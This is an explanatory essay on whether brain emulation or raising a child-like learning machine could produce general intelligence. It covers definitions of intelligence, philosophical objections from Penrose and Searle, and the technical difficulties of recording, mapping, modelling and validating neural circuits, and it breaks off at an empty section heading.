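# Could brain simulation or child-like development produce general intelligence?

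## What is claimed, and what would count as general intelligence?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that can learn and perform a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as a person can. Two of the oldest proposals for building one copy the only known example, the human being. One is to reproduce the brain in a computer. The other is to build a fairly simple learner and let it grow up as a child does, with things to explore and people to teach it. Some supporters also predict that general intelligence will appear once such a system passes a critical level of size, detail or experience.

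### The two proposals

A brain works mainly through cells called neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and when its voltage crosses a threshold, it sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, and makes the receiving neurons more or less likely to spike. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes how strong they are, which is a large part of how animals learn. Copying a brain therefore requires a list of its neurons, a map of its synapses (a connectome) and rules for how each cell responds to its inputs. A computer can then simulate the network in small time steps, calculating which neurons spike and how those spikes affect other neurons.

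*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers traced the connectome of an adult fruit fly from microscope images, and that models running on this map have predicted neural responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming. The brain route to AGI would apply the same procedure to a human brain.

The child-like proposal is to teach a program the way a child is raised, rather than to copy the brain's wiring. Ben Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher who helped to found the field of AGI, described an attempt to raise what he called an "artificial baby". His software, Novamente, controlled a humanoid figure in a three-dimensional world built on a video-game engine, while a human teacher controlled a second figure. The two could play fetch, or the teacher could hide an object to test whether the program would treat it as still existing. The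 plan was for the baby to learn everything it needed from its own experience and its teacher, but Goertzel thought the software was perhaps 40 percent complete, and the figure still walked awkwardly. Alan Turing had already suggested in 1950 that engineers build a machine with a child's mind and then educate it.

A copy of an adult's brain would retain what the adult had learned, whereas a developing machine has to acquire its own knowledge. The two approaches could also be combined by emulating an infant's brain and raising it. The brain modeller specifies how neurons affect one another, and the builder of a child machine specifies how it changes with experience. Both expect reasoning, language and planning to arise from these lower-level processes, without being programmed directly.

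### Networks that learn

Most present-day AI also depends on that expectation, though it borrows much less from biology. An artificial neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to each other. A unit multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, which plays the part of a synapse's strength, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

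where $b$ is a further adjustable number. Most such networks have no spikes, and their units have no shape.

Training finds good weights for a network. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, a network that started with random weights can recognise cats in photographs it was not trained on, even though nobody wrote a rule for cats into it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts this with conventional programs, whose behaviour an engineer can follow rule by rule.

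Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A robot might get a reward for staying upright or for reaching a toy. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to make it useful. They do not copy the wiring of a brain or the upbringing of a child.

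### Simulation and emulation

Here, "brain simulation" means any running computer model of a brain's neurons and connections, whether or not anyone measured the wiring. A brain emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves as the brain does for the same reasons.

Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation in this way too, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, but they use "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the dynamics that produced them. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report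 that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

By their definition, the diary model is a simulation of its author, but in the wide sense it isn't a brain simulation because it contains no model of anyone's neurons. They also don't keep strictly to the narrow sense, since they describe runs that tested what large computers could handle as "simulations approaching human-brain scale".

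Emulation is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven properties, including the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the capacity of synapses to change, and set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation. A model can reach that minimum and still be a poor likeness of the living animal, because how well its predictions match the animal is measured separately.

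Researchers have argued publicly about how detailed a brain simulation must be. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, attacked a rival model that Dharmendra Modha of IBM had compared to a cat's brain. Scientific American reported that Markram thought the model's neurons and synapses were too simple for it to be called a simulation.

### Where the proposals sit in the field

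Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist designs for AGI. In a symbolic system, programmers write down knowledge and rules. The builders of Cyc expected to encode at least a million everyday facts, according to Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026). Emergentists expect abstract thought to arise from simpler processes, which may or may not imitate neurons and can include programs that evolve by mutation and selection. Hybrid designs combine symbolic and emergentist approaches. Universalists begin with a mathematically ideal agent that has unlimited computing power, then look for versions that could run. Their best-known ideal, AIXI, is uncomputable, so no computer could run it exactly.

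Brain simulation is an emergentist approach, and *Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a blog summary of Goertzel's scheme, lists Blue Brain under that heading. Child-like development is harder to place. *A world survey of artificial brain projects* (2010) treats it separately from brain simulation. *Part I*, by de Garis, Chen and colleagues, covers large-scale brain simulations. *Part II*, by Goertzel and colleagues, covers designs that follow the brain's organisation more loosely, and gives developmental robotics its own category alongside the symbolic, emergentist and hybrid ones.

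CogPrime is a hybrid design that includes formal logic and some built-in language rules, yet *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) proposes to teach it along a path roughly like that of a human child. Child-like development is a way of acquiring knowledge, and a designer can combine it with almost any architecture. If a machine taught this way fails, the cause may therefore be its architecture, its upbringing or both.

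Part II of the 2010 survey concluded that nobody could yet tell whether copying the brain's architecture, the broad arrangement of its parts, would be enough to reproduce even roughly what a brain does.

Language models have since removed part of one objection to emergentist designs. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that no one had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from a purely emergentist system. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) he withdrew the part about language, because language models are "reasonably emergentist" and handle complex language well. That classification is open to dispute, since *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogenous* (2023) counts GPT-4 as a hybrid because it can call on symbolic tools such as the Wolfram Alpha calculator. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) still describes abstract reasoning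 as difficult for systems without explicit symbols, and predicts that human-level AI will come from a combination of approaches.

### Three separate claims

Someone who says that brain simulation or a child machine "will lead to" general intelligence may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the approach could work in principle, that it could work in practice and soon enough to matter, or that intelligence would appear suddenly at a critical point.

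The claim in principle is that if a brain's activity produces intelligence, a machine that reproduces the activity that matters should be intelligent too. Goertzel thought this obvious in 2007. He added that if the brain turned out to rely on large-scale quantum effects, engineers would only need to build a quantum computer instead of an ordinary one.

He was less confident about the schedule. He thought higher cognition was so poorly understood that the brain route would take until about 2040, unless AGI arrived by another path first and helped to map the brain. For a design based on computer science he suggested 2020, or as little as five years for his own project with enough money. No AGI had appeared by either of the earlier dates. In 2009 Markram said that building a human brain was not impossible and that it could happen within ten years. Nobody had built a human brain in a computer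 by 2019, which is strong evidence against his timetable but hardly any evidence that it can't be done.

Whether an approach produces AGI "soon enough to matter" depends on how soon rival approaches succeed. If engineers reach AGI by another method, a brain emulation that arrives decades later may still be a major achievement in neuroscience, but it will not be the method that first produced AGI.

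A property emerges when it arises from the interaction of parts that lack it. This can happen gradually, although people often use the word "emergence" as if it implied a sudden change. Children's command of language, for example, emerges over years from neurons that individually know no words. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogenous* mentions researchers who believe that thinking will "automatically emerge" from networks of simple units, and calls it profoundly risky to leave critical design goals to emerge. But even automatic emergence need not be abrupt. It involves a critical point only if behaviour changes in kind at a particular size, level of detail or amount of experience, as water does when it freezes. Either brain simulation or child-like development could succeed by slow improvement, without any such point.

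### What would count as success

The most familiar standard is breadth. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) aimed for a system with the broad range of abilities found in humans. For a practical test, they used a 2005 proposal by Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson wanted one educable system that could learn any of the jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, fails this test because it could not take up another problem without substantial reprogramming by people.

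Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter removed the human yardstick. In their definition of 2007, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment that sends it observations and rewards. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments with suitably bounded rewards. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. $K$ is uncomputable, so a real agent's score can only be approximated. Goertzel accepted the general idea for CogPrime, but he wanted to give more weight to environments like those of everyday human life and to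 account for the computing resources an agent uses.

François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two learners reach the same level on equally unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less built-in knowledge and needed less experience.

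A language model that passes the examinations for lawyers and doctors and also writes working software would go a long way toward meeting the standard of breadth. The remaining doubts would concern jobs it cannot yet do. Those examinations would reveal little about its score on Legg and Hutter's measure, which sums performance over a range that includes countless environments unlike anything in human writing. The measure also sets no threshold for counting as "general". Chollet would consider how much the model had read. If its training text would fill many human lifetimes, a student who reached the same standard in law after a few years of study has shown more intelligence in his sense, at least in that subject. To match the student, the model would have to learn tasks unlike its training from as little practice as a person needs. Wang traces many current debates about language models to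 one reading of "general", on which an AGI is anything that can solve the problems humans can solve.

The choice of standard also affects the two proposals unequally. An emulation of a practising lawyer would have her skills from the first day, but a perfect emulation of a newborn would fail at every one of Nilsson's jobs, as would even the best child machine when first switched on. Wang and Goertzel allowed for this in 2007 by requiring an AGI only to have the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". Potential is hard to measure in advance, so the practical evidence for a machine that is still developing is how fast and how widely it learns, and whether it keeps learning.

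## Would a faithful copy of a brain be intelligent?

The case for the brain route in principle needs no theory of how intelligence works. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in three steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an artificial intelligence of at least human level.

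He concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless something, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, stops people from using their ability to build it.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ appear to do. He thinks people will be able to emulate the brain because a computer can in principle simulate the microscopic physics of any machine as closely as desired, and because science keeps getting better at modelling living things. He stipulates that intelligence is measured entirely by what a system does and is disposed to do, so a system that behaves as an intelligent brain does is intelligent by that measure.

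For a copy of a brain to have general intelligence, the behaviour it reproduces must include learning. A model whose synapses never changed might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes, but it could not learn a new job. The argument also supports only human-level intelligence, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent than the person copied.

### Could a brain do something that no computer can?

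If a nonphysical mind intervened in the brain, the brain would not be a machine in Chalmers's sense. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form of it, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1996) accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer could imitate it. He starts from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that nobody can prove by following those rules. A mathematician who trusts the rules can still see that the statement is true. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding cannot consist in following rules, so no program can reproduce it. An unconvinced reviewer of his book *Shadows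 of the Mind* wrote in the London Review of Books that, on this argument, no computer could match even the brain's inputs and outputs.

The weak step is the mathematician's trust that $F$ is consistent. Standard systems of arithmetic can prove that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, so a machine following $F$ can prove this too. The mathematician does better than the machine only if she knows that $F$ is consistent. To apply the argument to her own brain, she would have to know which rules it follows and that they never lead to a contradiction. If the rules are too complicated for her to identify, or if she sometimes makes mistakes, Gödel's theorem does not rule out a computer imitating her.

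The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people think with loosely organised procedures that improve through experience, not with fixed recipes for particular problems. Penrose answered that his argument also covers those procedures. If he is right, a child machine that runs on a computer would fail for the same reason as a simulated brain, because its learning is also carried out by a program.

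Penrose expects the missing ingredient to come from physics that nobody has worked out yet, at the transition between quantum events and ordinary large-scale ones. He suggests that it acts in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. To show that the idea is coherent, he imagines a universe in which fixed mathematical laws determine the future but no computer could calculate it. A system can obey laws without being computable, so showing that the brain is a machine is not enough to show that a computer can emulate it.

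Goertzel's fallback, a quantum computer, would not answer Penrose's objection, because quantum computers cannot perform noncomputable operations either. Chalmers replies more broadly that an artificial intelligence need not be a computer, so if brains use some noncomputable process, engineers might build a device that uses it too. Artificial intelligence would then still be possible, but not by running a brain as software.

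In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found little physical evidence for Penrose's proposal and no sign that quantum effects matter to the brain beyond ordinary chemistry. They cited estimates that the relevant quantum states last at most about $10^{-13}$ seconds, some ten orders of magnitude too short to affect neural signalling. Supporters of quantum theories replied that some mechanism might protect the states for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom assume computability, and they think attempts at emulation could test this assumption. If accurate models kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be some evidence against the assumption.

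### Chaos, noise and missing detail

Brain signals vary continuously, while a digital computer stores each number with limited precision. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a surprisingly common reason for doubt, and it is an easy one to answer. If a computer uses $M$ bits for a signal, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about

$$20\log_{10}(2^M) \approx 6M \text{ decibels},$$

so each extra bit halves the error. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain contain background noise of tens of microvolts. A 16-bit number that covers a range of ten millivolts has steps of about 0.15 microvolts, far below that noise.

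Small errors can still grow, because almost identical starting states drift apart in a chaotic system, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. No scan will be perfect, so a copied brain would soon stop matching the original spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore don't require an exact match. The original brain is noisy, and would probably not repeat itself exactly if rewound. The copy's errors need only be smaller than this natural noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done. Suppose random events at a few synapses determine whether a woman chooses tea or coffee. If she chooses tea and her copy chooses coffee, the copy has failed to predict her choice, but it is no less intelligent than she is.

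This reply works only if the details that a model leaves out behave like noise. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. An engineer can work out what a computer will do from its logic operations, without following the electric currents in every component. The same approach fails for turbulent fluids, because the smallest movements keep affecting the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like that at every scale. They note that stimulating individual neurons can influence a sensory decision. This shows that a model should include individual neurons, but not that it needs every molecule. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

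A scan of preserved tissue would also miss anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, such as a telephone number someone was keeping in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. They do not expect it to lose everything, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped.

### Does the copy need a body?

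A brain normally receives signals from the eyes, skin and muscles, and sends signals that move the limbs. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research showing that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They therefore plan for three connected programs. One runs the brain, another turns its motor signals into movements of a simulated body, and the third calculates how the surroundings respond and what the body would sense. A robot could replace the simulated body.

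Some learned skill lies outside the brain. Circuits in the spinal cord can learn, and the networks that control standing and stepping are very flexible. If engineers attached a copied brain to a standard cord, the copy might need the equivalent of months of rehabilitation, with its body essentially paralysed at first. The cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one ten-thousandth of the brain's number, so copying it too would add almost no work. Hormones, nutrients and other chemicals from the body also affect the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's small-molecule chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change no faster than once a second. They expect this chemistry to be fairly simple to model compared with the brain.

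The body therefore adds to what engineers must model, but that is no reason to think they can't model it. An adult copy also doesn't seem to need a perfect body to be intelligent, since people with severe spinal injuries still reason and learn.

### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected that a program could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English instructions for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to send back answers. Even if his answers were as good as a native speaker's, he would not understand a word. Since he would be doing everything the program does, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

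Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that simulates the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied with another thought experiment, in which a man follows instructions to turn valves in a set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it is absurd to suppose that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but lack the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

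Searle's opponents can say that understanding belongs to the whole system, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker knows Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the entire system and still not understand Chinese. He does not dispute the emulation's abilities, since he grants from the start that the pipes give the right answers. Penrose, by contrast, would expect even an accurate computer emulation to fail at some things people can do.

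Searle also remarks that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Legal advice, unlike rain, is information, so a client can use it whether it comes from a person or a simulation. Chalmers thinks that a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would be conscious, but general intelligence as defined here does not require consciousness.

### Copying an adult or raising a generic brain

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "individual brain emulation" for a copy of one person's brain, such as the practising lawyer's, that keeps most of that person's memories and skills. A species-generic emulation must show the full range of behaviour and learning ability typical of humans, but need not resemble any particular person.

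Researchers could try to build a generic brain without scanning a whole person. They might use the average number of neurons of each type and the average probability that one type connects to another, then have a computer choose the individual connections at random. The result could have as many neurons and synapses as the lawyer's brain, and might even go through something like sleep and waking, but it would know no law and speak no language. What a person has learned depends on which synapses are strong, and averaging across many people loses that information. For example, averaging the brains of an English speaker and a Chinese speaker would be very unlikely to produce a brain that spoke either language.

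To acquire knowledge, a generic brain would need a body to explore with, plasticity that works as it does in a living brain, and something like a childhood among people who teach it. Simulating a brain then becomes a way of building a child machine. Its starting state would also have to be chosen carefully, because growth has already organised a newborn's brain into something other than a random network.

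An adult copy and a simulated infant have different requirements. The adult copy depends above all on the scan, because errors in its connections could destroy knowledge that nobody knows how to restore. It could work for a short time with incomplete plasticity. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model meant to run faithfully for only a few days could probably ignore the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week. Such a model would still not meet the minimum requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, which include the growth and pruning of connections.

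A simulated infant could tolerate more errors in individual connections than a copy of the lawyer could, but the rules for how its brain changes would have to work for years. Speed would also matter more. At a tenth of natural speed, an eighteen-year upbringing would take 180 years, while the copy of the lawyer could finish an hour's work in ten hours.

A generic model as large as a human brain that showed little intelligence would begin to count against the emulation argument only if its neurons and plasticity were accurate and it had been given a suitable upbringing.

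### From possible to feasible

If the brain's behaviour is computable, and some level of detail is enough to reproduce it, then general intelligence in a computer is possible. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people building a copy of the brain would need a database of its parts and the rules by which those parts affect one another, but would not need to understand how these produce intelligence.

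The argument does not show that anyone can obtain that database and those rules, or run the result on a computer that people could build. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a computable process may still be infeasible to compute. Chalmers's prediction that people will manage it within centuries therefore depends on continued scientific progress as well as on the principle.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, took part in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said those involved largely agreed that the report was not really a roadmap, because it contained no concrete plan for making emulation both possible and feasible. The report dealt mostly with how to record the brain's structure. It did not explicitly address how to work out the behaviour of a component whose inner workings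 are unknown, and without that, a complete map of the brain could not be run as a simulation. The emulation argument includes no estimate of what solving that problem would cost or when it might be solved.

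## How is a brain turned into a running model?

Koene argued that a map of the brain cannot run until someone works out how its parts behave. Modellers therefore record an animal's neurons while it is alive and map its wiring after it dies. They then choose equations for the neurons and synapses, fit the parameters they could not measure, connect the model to a body, and test it on data they did not use for fitting.

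### Recording the living brain

Modellers use some recordings to help set the model's unknown values and keep others back to check the result. The ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that records every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal.

A glass pipette sealed to a single cell can measure its voltage more than 10,000 times a second, but usually for no more than a few hours. Arrays of electrodes detect spikes from dozens to thousands of nearby neurons. To follow more cells, researchers use calcium imaging. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so they alter the animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. They have followed about a million neurons in a mouse this way, at roughly one frame a second. The protein also responds slowly.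 One version takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and 150 to lose half of it, so spikes a few milliseconds apart blur together.

Other proteins respond directly to voltage and can reveal single spikes, but they are much dimmer. The strong light they need damages the cells, which typically limits a session to minutes. Human brain scanners don't require surgery, but they show less detail. Even a high-resolution functional MRI image combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre.

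### Mapping the wiring

To map the wiring, researchers preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry spikes to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. A tracing error in any of them can cut off the rest of the axon or join it to the wrong cell.

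In expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. They can also label particular proteins and give each neuron a molecular barcode. Fragments with the same barcode belong to the same cell, even if a slice between them is missing.

### Turning a neuron into an equation

The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, a single voltage without any shape. Input pushes the voltage up, and a leak pulls it back towards its resting value:

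$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + RI$$

Here $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the incoming current and $R$ the resistance of the cell's membrane. The time constant $\tau$ determines how quickly the voltage responds. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and returns the voltage to rest.

Suppose that $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and a steady input is worth 20 millivolts, meaning that $RI = 20$. Starting from rest, the voltage follows

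$$V(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = 20\,(1 - e^{-t/20})$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. It reaches 15 millivolts when $e^{-t/20} = 1/4$, so $t = 20\ln 4$, or about 28 milliseconds. The climb then starts again, and the neuron fires roughly 36 times a second. (This ignores the refractory period, a short pause after each spike during which a real neuron cannot fire.) With an input worth 14 millivolts, the neuron would never fire, because the voltage would level off just below the threshold. An input worth 40 millivolts would make it fire about 106 times a second, so doubling the original input almost triples the rate.

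A computer can approximate the same climb in steps of one millisecond. At each step it raises the voltage by a twentieth of the gap that remains between it and 20 millivolts. The voltage rises by 1 millivolt, then by 0.95, and crosses the threshold on the twenty-eighth step. In a network the input varies, because each spike arriving at a synapse changes the current by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength.

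Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a neuron with this model takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of brain time. *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks* uses the model for networks of 4,000 cells and describes it as a useful model of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But the basic form of the model cannot produce the bursts of spikes that some real neurons fire.

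Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more detailed model in 1952, based on measurements of a giant nerve fibre in the squid. It represents the channels through which charged atoms cross the membrane:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\text{Na}}m^3h(V-E_{\text{Na}}) - g_{\text{K}}n^4(V-E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}(V-E_{\text{L}})$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each $g$ is the maximum conductance of one channel type, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that channel's current would stop. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ range from 0 to 1, describe how far the channels' gates are open, and have their own equations. Together, the equations produce spikes without a separate rule. As the voltage rises, sodium channels open and drive it higher. They then shut while potassium channels open and bring it back down. This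 level of detail takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond.

Multi-compartment models also represent the neuron's shape. They divide its branches into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, so a signal's effect can depend on where it arrives. Inputs that reach the same branch together may set off a local spike there, which a point neuron cannot represent. Two to five segments may be enough for many purposes, although some models have thousands, and each additional segment requires more computation. Simulating individual atoms is not yet feasible, because such simulations typically cover billionths of a second or less, and a few millionths at most, while many of the changes in a channel take milliseconds or longer.

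### What the map leaves out

An electron microscope can show which cells contact the neuron in the worked example, but it does not measure $\tau$, $R$, the threshold or each contact's effect in millivolts. These depend partly on the types of receptor at the synapses and on the channels in the membrane, and the microscope reveals little about either. Its images do contain some clues, such as the size of a synapse, which reliably predicted its strength in an experiment on mouse cortex cited by Zanichelli and colleagues.

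Neurons also respond to neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Many are small proteins called neuropeptides, which can linger because the brain has no dedicated mechanism for clearing them. Hundreds of neuropeptides may interact, but researchers have tested sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also influence neurons, and nobody knows how much of their activity a model must include.

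*Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) examines which computations the wiring of a network without loops rules out, whatever the properties of its neurons. It concludes that researchers need to know more about those properties before they can identify such limits. Wiring is still useful as a constraint on a model that is also fitted to other data, as in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024).

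A wiring map shows the result of what the animal has learned, but not the rules by which new experience changes the connections. For general intelligence, this is the most serious omission. Without those rules, a copied brain could use its old skills but could not learn a new job, so it would not be generally intelligent.

Modellers have candidate rules for plasticity. In one family, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The simplest versions do not capture the effects of bursts or firing rate. Rules that only strengthen connections between neurons that fire together need a stabilising mechanism, because stronger connections cause more joint firing, which strengthens them further.

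Researchers struggle to tell which learning rule a brain follows, because lasting changes take hours or days and involve chains of chemical reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue. A model with the wrong rule could match an hour of recorded activity but later fail to learn or lose what it had already learned.

### Many models fit the same recording

Modellers used to adjust unknown numbers by hand until a simulated neuron behaved like a recorded one. Many now use programs that generate thousands of candidate models and repeatedly vary the best ones, or that reduce the error step by step, much as in training an artificial neural network. These methods can find a model that fits the recording, but other models with very different numbers may fit equally well.

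Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how large this problem can be even in a tiny circuit. They studied the pyloric rhythm of the lobster, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons in the stomach's nervous system fire in turn. Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage nearly constant. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

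About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. On every feature, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, fell within the animals' range. For six of the seven synapses, these successful circuits covered the whole range of strengths tested. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, nearly always had to be weak.

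Prinz and colleagues also chose three successful circuits and looked for close matches, meaning circuits that differed from the chosen one by less than 10 percent on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and the strengths of most synapses still varied over the full range. Circuits with identical wiring and synaptic strengths could also produce very different rhythms if their neurons had different properties, so even a map that included every synaptic strength would not have been enough to determine what a circuit did.

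In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models could show that real circuits vary this much from one animal to another. But even if all real lobsters had the same circuit, brain simulation would still be difficult, because a modeller who had only the rhythm could not tell which of the 452,516 circuits it was.

Unrecorded neurons make it even harder to infer synaptic interactions from recordings. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) describes a circuit of four neurons in which an observer records only two. A recorded neuron may be less ready to fire because it has just fired or because a hidden neuron is inhibiting it, and these two causes can look almost the same in the data.

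### Why interventions help

When two neurons tend to fire together, the first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both. Longer passive recording may never distinguish these explanations if the neurons keep firing together. An experimenter can test which explanation is right by activating the first neuron alone. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons light-sensitive channels or pumps, then use light to make them fire or fall silent with millisecond timing.

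The lobster models show why this narrows the choice. In some of the successful circuits, LP has no synapse onto the neuron that sets the pace of the rhythm, while in others it strongly inhibits that neuron. Silencing LP could not change the pace in the first kind of circuit, but it might well change it in the second. One experiment could therefore eliminate many candidates, even though they all reproduce the undisturbed rhythm.

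Zanichelli and colleagues report that interventions let modellers fit neurons' responses with far less data than passive recordings require. They add that many sets of parameters can fit even extensive passive recordings when the connectome is known. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* presents a somewhat more hopeful view, citing theoretical work in which a fixed wiring diagram allowed many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to choose among them. Whether that holds for a real brain depends on how closely the model's equations match the real neurons.

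Interventions also have practical limits. Calcium imaging often misses individual spikes in the neurons that respond, and the light used to stimulate one cell can interfere with the light used to record another. Physical and ethical limits will probably always prevent brain-wide recordings of single cells in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the result to larger brains. They describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

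### Connecting a body and testing the model

Modellers can use physics software developed for robotics, which already calculates how limbs move and meet the ground, to build the simulated body that Sandberg and Bostrom planned. A body is useful for testing the brain model partly because it lets mistakes build up. A wrong step changes the model's next sensory input, and therefore what it does after that.

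Modellers also need a way to check whether a model's internal activity is right. In a test called ZAPBench, a program receives ten seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and must predict the next thirty seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings contain one frame a second, too few to show individual spikes. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the first approaches tested included general methods for predicting time series and video. A program can therefore attempt the test without containing anything like a brain, so a good score alone would not show that it is an emulation.

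Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed judging behaviour instead. A virtual animal would pass their "embodied Turing test" if it behaved like the real one in new surroundings, whatever happened inside it. Passing would be good evidence of animal-like ability but weak evidence of a faithful copy. A stricter test would silence the same neurons in the animal and the model and compare what both did next, using only interventions that weren't used to fit the model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which compares 12 landmark simulations, found that they modelled connections well but did little to validate behaviour. It says the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

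### When is a model an emulation?

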